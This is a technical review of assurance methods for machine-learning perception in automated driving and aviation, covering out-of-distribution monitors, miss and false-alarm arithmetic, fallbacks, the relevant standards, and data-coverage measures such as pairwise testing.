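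Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network, using the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector. The detector did best on sets showing objects for which the network had no label, so every output on them was wrong. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images differed in brightness, blur or pixelation, or contained adversarial attacks. An unfamiliar input is different from a wrong output in any task, but these percentages come from small images and simple labelling tasks, so they do not predict performance on a road.

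*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises methods that assume performance must fall whenever the data change, because they raise many false alarms when a change is harmless.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. That is the right test if the monitor is meant to stop errors from reaching the brakes, but errors are difficult to predict. Across 54 tests, one monitor caught an average of 77% of the errors, and 68% of its alarms were correct. The researchers had removed the network's own mistakes from the examples of normal behaviour used to build the monitor. Without that step, it caught an average of 75% of the errors.

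A missed sign is the most dangerous error a stop-sign detector can make, and the hardest to notice. The error monitor in the runway experiment examines the network's internal values for each box the model draws, so it has nothing to examine when the model misses the runway. An image without a detection is still suspicious there, because every image inside the domain contains a runway. But a road image without a stop sign is normal, so the same monitor would give no warning of a missed sign.

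An exclusion specifies operating conditions, so a monitor that measures those conditions is the best way to enforce it. The other two kinds of monitor are useful additions. For example, an error monitor can react to a failure in light rain, which a rain sensor would correctly accept because it is in scope.

### Detection rates in fog, rain and snow

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests out-of-distribution detectors on road scenes. A large pre-trained vision model turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A second model learns which lists are common among the training images, all taken in clear conditions, and flags uncommon ones. The results below are for one of the strongest combinations of the two models, with the alarm threshold set so that 5% of ordinary images raise a false alarm.

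| Condition | Share of images that the monitor missed |
|---|---|
| Thin artificial fog | 36% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial rain with drops on the lens | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real fog, night and snow | No more than 8% in each |

The two results for rain show that an artificial test can mislead. The artificial images had obvious drops on the lens, while the real ones showed only the effects of rain on the scene. A developer who tested only on artificial rain would have expected no misses, but the miss rate on real rain was about one in three.

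The choice of detector matters even more. Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing detectors on images with thick artificial fog. One missed only 6% of the images, but five missed at least 90%. For comparison, a detector that flagged a random 5% of images would have missed 95%.

If the monitor fails to flag thin fog, this may do no harm, because the stop-sign detector may work well in it. The more serious problem is that an image can be outside the requirement's scope and still look familiar to the monitor. If the requirement covers fog down to a visibility of 80 metres, developers should train the detector on plenty of images at 90 metres. An image at 75 metres will then look familiar, although it is out of scope. Good training data near the boundary therefore makes out-of-distribution detection less suitable for enforcing that boundary.

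Keser and colleagues also tested whether filtering out unfamiliar images improves results. They took networks trained to label every pixel in images of European streets and tested them on images of Indian roads. Discarding the least familiar 75% of the images raised one network's average overlap with the correct regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. The monitor did find riskier images, but a car could not ignore three quarters of its camera frames for a gain of about six percentage points.

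### The arithmetic of missed detections

Let $e$ be the exposure of the excluded class, $m$ the share of its inputs that the monitor misses, and $f$ the share of those missed inputs on which the component fails. The excluded class then causes failures on a share

$$c = e \times m \times f$$

of all inputs. Suppose that 0.5% of inputs are in dense fog and the monitor misses 10% of them. If the component fails every time the monitor does, $c$ = 0.5% × 10% × 100% = 0.05%. For the fleet in the exclusion record, this amounts to 250 hours a year of driving in dense fog with a failed detector and no alarm.

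| Change from the first row | Exposure | Monitor misses | Component fails | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Foggier routes | 2% | 10% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate as in Keser and colleagues' real rain | 0.5% | 35% | 100% | 0.175% |
| Better monitor | 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 0.005% |
| Component still finds 40% of signs | 0.5% | 10% | 60% | 0.03% |

Because the three numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Halving the exposure with a stricter dispatch rule may be much easier than halving the monitor's miss rate. Assuming that the component always fails is cautious, and it means developers don't have to test the component in conditions it wasn't designed for.

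A lower value of $f$ must describe only the inputs that the monitor misses, not the whole class. These may be mild cases that the component handles well, such as thin fog. They may also be the worst cases, for example if dirt on a shared lens obscures the view of both the monitor and the component. Multiplying the two average failure rates would then give too low a result.

It also matters whether the monitor misses 10% of frames or 10% of encounters with fog. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a monitor that missed 10% of frames would almost certainly raise an alarm within a tenth of a second. If it misses one fog bank in ten from beginning to end, some cars will drive through the fog without any alarm. The value of $c$ is 0.05% in both cases, so developers should report the miss rate for whole encounters as well as for frames.

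### False alarms

Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the dangerous images it rejects, the dangerous images it accepts, and the safe images it rejects. The last measure is the availability cost, which can be large when the condition is rare. If the monitor above raises an alarm on 1% of in-scope inputs, false alarms affect 99.5% × 1% = 0.995% of all inputs. Correct alarms affect 0.45%, so 69% of alarms are false. At the 5% rate that Keser and colleagues used for their comparison, 92% would be false, and a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce about three false alarms every two seconds.

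False alarms can cause accidents, as can the false detections that SR2 limits. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor that raises alarms too readily can make the wider system unsafe. Suppose 0.5% of inputs are out of scope, and a more sensitive setting halves the miss rate from 10% to 5% but doubles the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The new setting prevents failures on 0.025% of all inputs and adds false alarms on 0.995%. It reduces total harm only if the average false alarm does less than about a fortieth of the harm of a missed detection.

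Developers can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. If a monitor used the domain that Christensen and colleagues derive from recorded data, the limit they set on wrongly excluded conditions would be the monitor's intended false-alarm rate. A gentler response also makes each false alarm less disruptive. A car that slows slightly at the first alarm, and stops only if the alarm persists, can tolerate many more false alarms than one that brakes hard each time.

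### Thickening fog and the time to respond

Waiting for several frames to agree removes some false alarms but delays the true ones. In tests on overhead images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detection generally improved when the detector examined more images together. The study excluded the time needed to collect the images from its measurements because it depends on the application, but a requirement for a moving car must include that time.

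*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that conditions can change suddenly or gradually. A monitor that reacts to a sudden change may respond late to a gradual one, so tests should include both. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one data stream that switches to unfamiliar inputs early on and another in which their share rises in steps of five percentage points.

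For fog, the monitor has to react before visibility reaches the limit of the requirement. Let $V_{\text{limit}}$ be that limit, $v$ the rate at which visibility falls, $t_d$ the detection delay and $t_f$ the time that the fallback needs. The alarm must then trigger at a visibility of at least

$$V_{\text{alarm}} = V_{\text{limit}} + v\,(t_d + t_f).$$

Suppose visibility falls by 2 metres each second, the sensor needs 10 seconds to confirm the change, and the car needs another 10 seconds to stop. With a limit of 80 metres, the alarm must trigger at 120 metres, the figure in the exclusion record for dense fog. If visibility falls twice as fast, the alarm must trigger at 160 metres. With the sensor set to 120 metres, the car would then be in out-of-scope fog for the full 10 seconds it takes to stop, even though the sensor worked as designed.

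The fallback often takes longer than the detection. Driving to a lay-by two kilometres away, instead of stopping in the lane, takes 100 seconds at 20 metres per second. To allow for this, the alarm would have to trigger when visibility falls to 300 metres, which would end many journeys in harmless mist. The developers might prefer to slow the car as soon as visibility starts to fall. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes similar monitoring that detects an approaching limit and restricts what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe.

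### A stop is not always safe

A fallback can keep the vehicle moving with reduced capability or bring it to a stop. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that takes an automated vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry's standard definition of that condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The least risky option available may still be too risky. For example, a car that has stopped in a motorway lane in dense fog meets the definition, but the traffic behind it puts its passengers in serious danger.

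The developers therefore need evidence about the whole chain from the condition to the stop. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this into claims that the vehicle classifies the conditions correctly, recognises that it has left its domain, and actually carries out the manoeuvre. It also suggests recording how many of the manoeuvres reach a minimal risk condition. Let $s$ be this success rate, and suppose that the component stays in control whenever the fallback fails. The contribution then becomes

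$$c = e \times \bigl[m + (1-m)(1-s)\bigr] \times f.$$

With the original numbers and a success rate of 90%, the result is 0.5% × (10% + 9%) × 100% = 0.095%. This is almost twice the earlier figure, although the monitor has not changed.

In some conditions, the system can adapt the component instead of stopping. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates using a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather to bound the expected share of missed objects, and it states the resulting increase in false detections. If a lower threshold restored the required performance in moderate fog, the developers could keep moderate fog in scope with its own threshold. In dense fog, where the camera records no trace of the sign, no threshold would help.

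### When the remaining risk is tolerable

Even with restrictions, a monitor and a fallback, some exposure remains, and someone has to decide whether to tolerate it. Under the exclusion record for dense fog, the fleet drives in it unexpectedly for 100 minutes a year, out of 500,000 hours of driving. This small exposure can still cause collisions. If each car passes 10,000 stop signs a year, or 20 an hour, the fleet passes about 33 signs in those 100 minutes. A detector that finds 40% of them misses about 20. If a quarter of the misses lead to a collision, the fleet has about five collisions a year in a condition that its safety case excludes.

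The head of vehicle safety could hardly accept that figure. The developers would have to raise the alarm threshold, use a map to locate the signs, or slow the cars earlier. If the cars were slow enough that only one missed sign in 100 led to a collision, the fleet would average one such collision every five years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the collision would be at that speed and on the operator's limit for the combined risk from all excluded classes.

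## What do standards and regulators ask for?

Standards bodies and regulators ask developers to describe the conditions in which a component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and report where the component falls short. They rarely specify how finely to divide the conditions or how much data is enough, and several of their documents are drafts or non-binding guidance, so developers usually have to persuade an assessor rather than meet a fixed threshold.

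### The documents and their status

In aviation, the main text is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. The paper, which is guidance rather than law, lists objectives for anyone seeking approval and the ways of meeting them that EASA expects to accept. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024.

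EASA is using Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for binding rules. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal is EASA's response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation and says EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems.

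A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that develop aerospace standards, is writing an industry standard. EASA says in Issue 02 that it expects to refine its data requirements as the committee's work progresses.

For road vehicles, the central document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full international standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, in January 2025, applies the document to the stop-sign detector, with the same safety requirements and table of conditions. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS. His example draws on two older standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good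 enough for the situation. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a structure for describing an operational design domain.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in all sectors. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, Part 2 (2023) covers mathematical proof, and Part 3 covers statistical testing. The version of Part 3 cited here, ISO/IEC (2025), is a draft dated 8 December 2025 that was circulated for comment and may change. SCSC-153B, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), gives a broader list of objectives for autonomous systems. It states that the objectives are based more on theory than on practice, although several projects have applied them.

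The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. The guidance recommends that manufacturers test a device on data from its intended-use population and report results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages.

### Describing the conditions

All these texts call for a description of the operating conditions, but they differ on what the description applies to. EASA uses an operational domain for the system and an operational design domain for the machine-learning component inside it. Under objective DA-03, developers define the component's parameters and trace them to the corresponding system parameters where these exist. The component may need extra parameters that are irrelevant to the system as a whole, such as camera contrast or blur caused by vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the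 value of another.

Hawkins makes a similar distinction with different terms. The semantic input space describes the road and follows the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic input space describes the data, such as image size and resolution. Developers refine both as they learn which features affect the model's output.

Engineers can overlook a dimension, as the stop-sign table omits snow. To catch such omissions, EASA wants experts in both the surrounding system and the component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. It also wants developers to look for the categories of data that Kaakai and colleagues describe, including novelties, which reveal a missing parameter. ISO/IEC adds a method in which developers collect failures from the field and work back to the kinds of disturbance that caused them. This can reveal a dimension that no expert thought of, but only after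 the system has failed.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on how to get from the system's domain to the component's, and calls defining the two domains a key remaining challenge.

### Dividing the conditions

As an optional example, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes. Each operating parameter is one dimension, and developers choose how many intervals to divide it into based on the "granularity required" for that parameter. They then count the data points in each box. The grid behind the stop-sign table is built the same way.

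ISO/PAS 8800 takes its methods for deriving test cases from conventional software. Hawkins reports that developers must use an appropriate combination of these methods, which include equivalence classes, boundary values and guessing where errors may lie. The methods come from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. A trained model may not behave uniformly within an equivalence class, so developers still have to check how much performance varies inside each class.

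The ISO/IEC draft lets developers divide the data into regions, provided they justify the division and it does not skew the result. They must then evaluate each region of the domain against its own threshold. If the developers of the stop-sign detector divided the domain, this would rule out the loosest reading of MLR2, in which a single average covers the whole table. But division is optional, so they could still treat the whole domain as one region and evaluate the average.

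One of the draft's pass rules limits how far performance can drop from a baseline, so developers would need to add a minimum level of performance.

The FDA's subgroups serve as data classes, but they usually overlap. A 70-year-old woman counts toward the results for both women and older patients. Good results in both groups do not show that the device works for older women.

### Justifying exclusions

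EASA allows the component's domain to be narrower than the system's, so that the design covers only the conditions in which the model performs as required. EASA gives the example of stricter weather limits for the component than for the system. Developers may also use the model's performance to decide when to stop adjusting the domain. On its own, this permission would let them exclude every condition in which the model fails.

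As a safeguard, objectives DA-08 and DA-09 require developers to report any requirements that arise while they define the component's domain to the people responsible for the system, who assess their effect on safety. For example, if the component's domain includes light fog but not dense fog, and the aircraft may fly in dense fog, the safety assessment has to address that difference. AMLAS includes the same safeguard in its justification element J2.1.

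ISO/PAS 8800 contains a similar duty. According to Hawkins, developers must identify and report any case where the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. They must also list known weaknesses and the parts of the input space where each occurs. The stop-sign model passes only up to a haze level of 0.5, so developers would have to report thicker haze as a limitation, and the carmaker would have to decide what the car does in those conditions.

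These duties ensure that someone at system level learns of an exclusion, but they do not determine whether the reason for it is good enough. A regulator could accept an operating rule as a reason and reject a lack of data, but neither EASA's objectives nor the requirements that Hawkins restates rank reasons this way.

A filter in front of the model can also exclude frames from a requirement, and this is easier to miss. Hawkins describes an image-processing step that may reject frames with too little light, too much noise or signs of camera damage, and a rejected frame could trigger a safe state. SR1 requires detection in 95% of frames that contain a nearby sign, but it is unclear whether rejected frames count towards that figure. If they count as misses, the filter can reject at most 5% of the frames that contain a nearby sign. If they do not count, the filter could reject half of the frames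 that contain a nearby sign without lowering the detector's score.

Standards and regulators also expect developers to test conditions they have declared out of scope. For its robustness objective, LM-13, EASA asks for test cases from outside the expected data as well as difficult cases inside the domain, such as snow and fog. ISO/IEC treats behaviour outside the intended domain as a separate form of robustness. For example, developers might test a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany on Austrian German, so that users know what to expect if they try it in Austria. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objective ARC1-2 is that the system tolerates operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs.

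EASA and ISO/IEC both cover deliberate attacks. EASA expects tests with adversarial inputs, and the ISO/IEC draft treats adversarial robustness as part of robustness within the intended domain. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a driverless train whose developers excluded attacks. Under either text, the developers would have to defend that exclusion more fully.

Out-of-scope conditions can also be useful in training. The developers of the stop-sign detector removed foreign signs from their images, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests that a recogniser of British signs may become more robust if its training includes signs from other countries. EASA also allows the component's ranges to exceed the system's in exceptional cases, to improve the model. Developers can train on foreign signs and still test the requirement only on British ones.

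In medicine, the intended-use population sets the scope of the requirements. Its limits often do little to restrict use, because US doctors may use a device on patients outside the population for which the FDA cleared it. A manufacturer that excludes children from the intended use still has reason to find out how the device handles a child's scan.

### Showing that the data cover the conditions

Under EASA's objective DM-08, developers verify that the test data cover the component's whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". According to the agency, completeness has to be assessed case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement. Researchers have proposed ways to meet this demand, including the method that Stefani and colleagues applied to VerticalCAS.

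Objective LM-16 is more concrete. To confirm that verification is complete, developers have to evaluate the model's performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". The six dimensions of the stop-sign table form 15 pairs. If each pair of values has to appear, as in rain with fog or fog with darkness, the table contains

$$3 \times (4 \times 4) + 9 \times (4 \times 3) + 3 \times (3 \times 3) = 183$$

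pairs of values, compared with 1,728 full combinations. One image covers 15 pairs at once, so the work is far smaller than covering the whole table. But the objective does not specify whether developers must cover pairs of values or only pairs of parameters, or what performance they must reach in each.

Testing every pair of features can also miss dangerous combinations. Hawkins adds verification images of situations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, and his example is a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A test set could contain every pair of these three features without containing all three together. ISO/IEC requires tests on each disturbance separately and on "meaningful combinations" of them, which would include this case if the developers considered it meaningful.

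As written, the data requirement in Hawkins's example is the strictest of these, since it calls for samples of every viable combination in the table. The check he describes is looser. It counts images for single values, such as high rain, so it cannot show whether any of the rainy images also contain a damaged sign in the dark. Developers fill the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspect a random sample of the AI-generated ones.

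EASA asks for the training, validation and test sets each to be both complete and representative, but these two requirements conflict. Hawkins collected about 52,000 images, and a representative set of that size would more likely than not contain no image from a class with an exposure of one in 100,000. Adding images of rare classes makes the set complete but no longer representative. Developers can keep both properties by using separate test sets, or by averaging the results with each class weighted by its exposure.

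The texts also differ on how separate the test data must be. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point to appear in both the test set and the training or validation set. Two successive frames of the same sign are different data points, so one could still be in the training set and the other in the test set. ISO/IEC recommends that, as far as is practical, the test data be independent of the training data in meaning, which would keep the two frames in the same set. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images with each label for internal testing. If several images show the same physical sign, a random 20% would include near-copies of the training images, which would inflate the scores. His verification data come from people who took no part in development, which guards against this if they photograph other signs.

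EASA warns that if developers respond to a failed test by collecting more data and retraining, the old test set may no longer be valid, and they may need a new one.

### One word, different meanings

Developers who combine evidence from several standards should check the definitions, because some of the central words change meaning between them.

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
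| Operational design domain | The conditions for the machine-learning component (EASA) | The conditions for the whole vehicle (Hawkins) |
| Robustness | Behaviour in adverse conditions, separate from stability under small fluctuations in the input (EASA) | Maintaining performance under any circumstances, with stability as one part of it (ISO/IEC) |
| Representative data | Data sampled with the right distribution (EASA) | Images similar to those from the vehicle's own camera (Hawkins) |
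| Test data | Data held back for verifying the finished model (EASA) | Data that the development team uses while building the model (Safety-Critical Systems Club) |

The last row can cause trouble when a supplier reports 97% recall "on the test data". That figure may come from independent verification, or it may be the one used to choose among candidate models. In the second case it is likely to be too high, since the developers picked the model that scored well on those data.

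A requirement can be ambiguous even when its terms are defined. In Hawkins's version of SR2, when no stop sign is present, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He clearly means that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, though, the sentence forbids only a false-detection probability above 99%, so a detector that reported a sign in 90% of these frames would comply.

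### What the applicant has to decide

The applicant chooses the number of intervals, the number of images in each class and the performance threshold. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says it uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that its objectives fit many kinds of system, and it expects users to explain and justify how they interpreted those words. This is reasonable, since no single number would suit both an altimeter and a camera.

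The freedom to choose a breakdown also gives developers a reason to use coarse tables. A developer who merges the four values for rain into "none" and "some" halves the stop-sign table to 864 combinations, each easier to fill with data. This makes the data set look more complete without improving the detector. The justification that ISO/IEC requires for any breakdown is a useful check, and an assessor could ask for separate test results for the values that were merged.

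EASA advises developers to settle how they will select and verify their method for assessing representativeness before they use it, so that they don't justify a convenient result afterwards. ISO/IEC requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment. If they set none at the start of a project, however, they are allowed to define one during design in light of the model's baseline performance, so the threshold may reflect what the model can do instead of what safety requires.

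### Requirements for a robustness audit

Someone then has to judge whether the developer's choices and evidence are good enough. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that instruments such as Article 15 of the AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness, do not give auditors a working specification. It sets out "meta-requirements" for what any method of auditing robustness should support, whatever the system.

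To compile the list, they first searched the literature systematically and found 2,890 records. Of these, 74 passed their checks on relevance and quality, and these yielded 43 meta-requirements in 16 categories. They then surveyed 128 practitioners, who gave 5,504 ratings and 586 substantive comments. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. In response to the comments, they changed some wording and added a 44th meta-requirement, on external components and supply chains, which the practitioners did not rate.

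The survey is little help in setting priorities, because 41 of the 43 rated items were "strongly supported" and the other two were "supported". It measures whether practitioners consider the items relevant and workable, but Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether audits based on the list find more unsafe systems.

The framework is still useful for requirements over data classes because it treats robustness as specific to a condition. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence under one kind of change does not establish robustness under every other kind. An auditor needs a claim that names the component, the acceptable behaviour with its pass mark, and the conditions. "The detector finds 95% of signs in fog with visibility above 80 metres" could meet these criteria, but "the detector is robust to weather" would not, because it gives no pass mark or specific conditions.

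Access also limits what an auditor can check. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish querying the system from outside, inspecting the model's internal values, and seeing the documents and data behind it. An auditor who can only query the stop-sign detector could measure its recall in fog, but would need the developers' records to find out why they excluded dense fog or whether they moved the boundary after a failed test.

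## How is coverage of the classes measured?

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of in-scope classes that contain at least one data point. If developers have images for 1,600 of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table, coverage is 92.6%. Developers can also count pairs of values, measure the space between data points, or compare the mix of conditions in the data with the mix expected in operation. A data set can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

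### The coverage ratio

Stefani and colleagues define the ratio for the parameters of an operational design domain. They divide the range of each parameter into intervals, or bins, and write $B_i$ for the bins of parameter $i$. All combinations of bins form the full space:

$$\mathcal{B} = B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_n.$$

Developers then remove the combinations that cannot occur or cannot contribute to a hazard. The combinations that remain form the reduced space, $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$. The coverage ratio is the share of this space that contains data:

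$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|}.$$

Stefani and colleagues accept the coverage only if this ratio equals 1. Otherwise, their analysis produces a list of the missing combinations. The developers create new scenarios from the list, add the results to the data and recalculate the ratio.

Developers can raise the coverage ratio by adding data or by excluding more combinations from the reduced space. If 1,600 of 1,728 combinations are covered, excluding the 128 empty ones raises coverage to 100% without any new images. The reliability of a coverage figure therefore depends on how well the exclusions are justified.

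A class counts as covered once it contains a single data point, so one mislabelled image can make an empty class look covered. Coverage is limited evidence even when the labels are correct. Stefani and colleagues describe it as evidence that someone has tested a region, not that the model behaves correctly there. They compare this with Voas's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting a data point in a class meets only the first of these conditions. For example, the only image of a stop sign in heavy rain at night might show a large sign a few metres away, which almost any detector would find.

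The ratio also gives every class the same weight. If developers weight each class by its exposure, they get the share of operation that falls in covered classes, which can be very different from the unweighted ratio. A data set with images for 400 of the 1,728 combinations covers 23% of the table, but those 400 might account for 99% of the signs a car passes. The unweighted figure is more useful for finding rare, untested conditions, and the weighted figure is more useful for estimating how often the car will encounter them.

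### VerticalCAS: 2,001 combinations out of 76,416

Stefani and colleagues demonstrate their method on VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The method starts by grouping related parameters, because this changes which parameters the later steps handle. VerticalCAS has only five variables, so they skip this step.

The next step is the dependency analysis, which identifies the two relationships behind the altitude limit and the exclusion of diverging encounters. Both follow from the laws of motion. Developers could fit a statistical model to a relationship known only from data, but the model alone would not reduce the number of combinations, because a strict coverage ratio includes unlikely combinations as well as likely ones. The model would mainly help developers decide which gaps to fill first.

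The third step is to turn the dependencies into constraints, and the fourth is to choose the bins. Bins should be narrower where a small change in a parameter has a greater effect on safety. For example, Stefani and colleagues suggest dividing time more finely while there is still enough time to react. In the case study, however, they assume that all parts of a range are equally critical, so they give each variable bins of equal width.

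| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical speed of own aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical speed of other aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The bins give 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, and the constraints reduce these by 60.2% to 76,416. According to a recalculation from the stated limits, the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the combinations, and excluding diverging encounters removes half of the rest. This exclusion wrongly removes some near collisions. Restoring them would add fewer than 500 combinations, or less than 1%, counted by the midpoints of the bins and assuming that both aircraft keep their vertical speeds.

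The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows.

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage ratio | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Missing | 185,545 | 74,415 |

The constraints remove more than half of the combinations still to be covered, but they also lower the coverage ratio because 4,454 of the 6,455 covered combinations (69%) lie in the excluded region. The likely reason is that many rows record the aircraft after an avoiding manoeuvre, when they are already moving apart. Percentages calculated before and after an exclusion are therefore not comparable, and developers should also report how many combinations are missing.

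The number of rows is an even poorer guide to coverage. Each covered combination could have about 300 rows on average, and many of these are probably successive moments of the same encounter. Even if every row had fallen in a different combination, 1.97 million rows would have covered at most 3.6% of the 55,296,000 combinations that existed before Stefani and colleagues merged values.

Nobody designed the VerticalCAS simulations for coverage, so the low ratio is not a criticism of VerticalCAS. A plot of altitude against time shows large areas without data, and developers can use the list of missing combinations to create new scenarios. They would need far fewer than 74,415 scenarios, because one simulated encounter passes through many combinations.

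### Pairs and triples of values

In a domain with many dimensions, developers cannot fill every class with data. Combinatorial coverage requires only that, for any choice of $t$ dimensions, the data contain every combination of their values, whatever the values of the other dimensions. When $t = 2$, this is called pairwise coverage. For the stop-sign table, the requirement grows as follows.

| Level of coverage | Combinations to cover | Images needed, at least |
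|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 4 |
| Pairs | 183 | 16 |
| Triples | 847 | 64 |
| All six dimensions | 1,728 | 1,728 |

The dimensions with the most values determine the last column. Rain and fog alone form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and each image can contain only one of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 images.

Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three or more conditions at once. Each image contains 20 triples of conditions, so a set of 16 images contains at most 320 of the 847 possible triples. Fog, ambient light and obscuration alone have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and 16 images would miss at least 20 of them. Developers who know of a dangerous triple, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, should add it to the set by hand.

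Testers of ordinary software accept this limitation because experience supports it. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues) cites case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors involved only one or two conditions. It is less clear that the same holds for image recognition, because fog, darkness and obscuration each remove some of the information in an image. A detector might cope with any two of them and fail when all three occur together.

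### Pairwise coverage of driving images

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch use ten dimensions to describe a scene in which a child steps into the road at a junction. The dimensions include the time of day, the state of the road surface and the child's contrast with the background. One constraint reduces the possible combinations of values to 9,216. The open-source tool PICT found 21 tests that cover all 321 pairs of values and 73 tests that cover all 2,217 triples. The researchers' eight existing scenarios covered 54.5% of the pairs, and 15 more tests from PICT covered the rest.

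They then compared these sets with random ones, repeating each draw 100 times. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. The random draws are meant to imitate data from unplanned driving, but they probably overstate its coverage. Real driving produces far more clear days than icy nights, so a car would need to collect many more images to cover the same pairs.

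Another experiment measured how many tests must be added when a model has left out a dimension. A model of roads and lanes had 1.8 trillion combinations, and PICT covered all its pairs with 420 tests. The researchers then added road friction with four values. Because all existing tests implicitly used normal friction, PICT had to generate 63 new ones. When the existing tests had random friction values instead, they almost always covered the new pairs already. The stop-sign table omits snow. If developers added it with four values and no existing image showed snow, they would need at least 12 new images to cover the 63 new pairs.

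Gladisch and colleagues also checked two public collections of street images. The images lacked detailed records of their conditions, so the researchers used the labels attached to the pixels. Each kind of object or surface became a dimension with two values, present or absent.

| Data set | Images | Dimensions | Pairs | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
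| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Three labels that never vary account for 195 of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the Cityscapes training set. The camera car and the area outside the region of interest appear in every labelled image, and the label for licence plates appears in none. Without these three, coverage of the other 31 dimensions would be about 98%. The streets in the images presumably had cars with licence plates, so the gap is in the labelling rather than in the scenes. The absence of tunnels from the validation set is a more useful finding, because validation on these images does not test a model in tunnels.

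These experiments show that pairwise coverage is practical and can reveal gaps. Gladisch and colleagues did not run a detector on a pairwise test set, so the experiments do not show whether such a set finds more failures. The pairs in the public data sets describe objects, so the 96.4% figure does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

### Repeated examples and unmatched scenes

One way to avoid giving full credit for a single data point is to let coverage rise gradually. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, use the formula

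$$\text{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n, c(s))}{n},$$

where $c(s)$ is the number of training scenes of type $s$ and $n$ is the number considered sufficient. If $n$ is 100, a type with 25 scenes has a coverage of 25%, and a type with 5,000 scenes has 100%.

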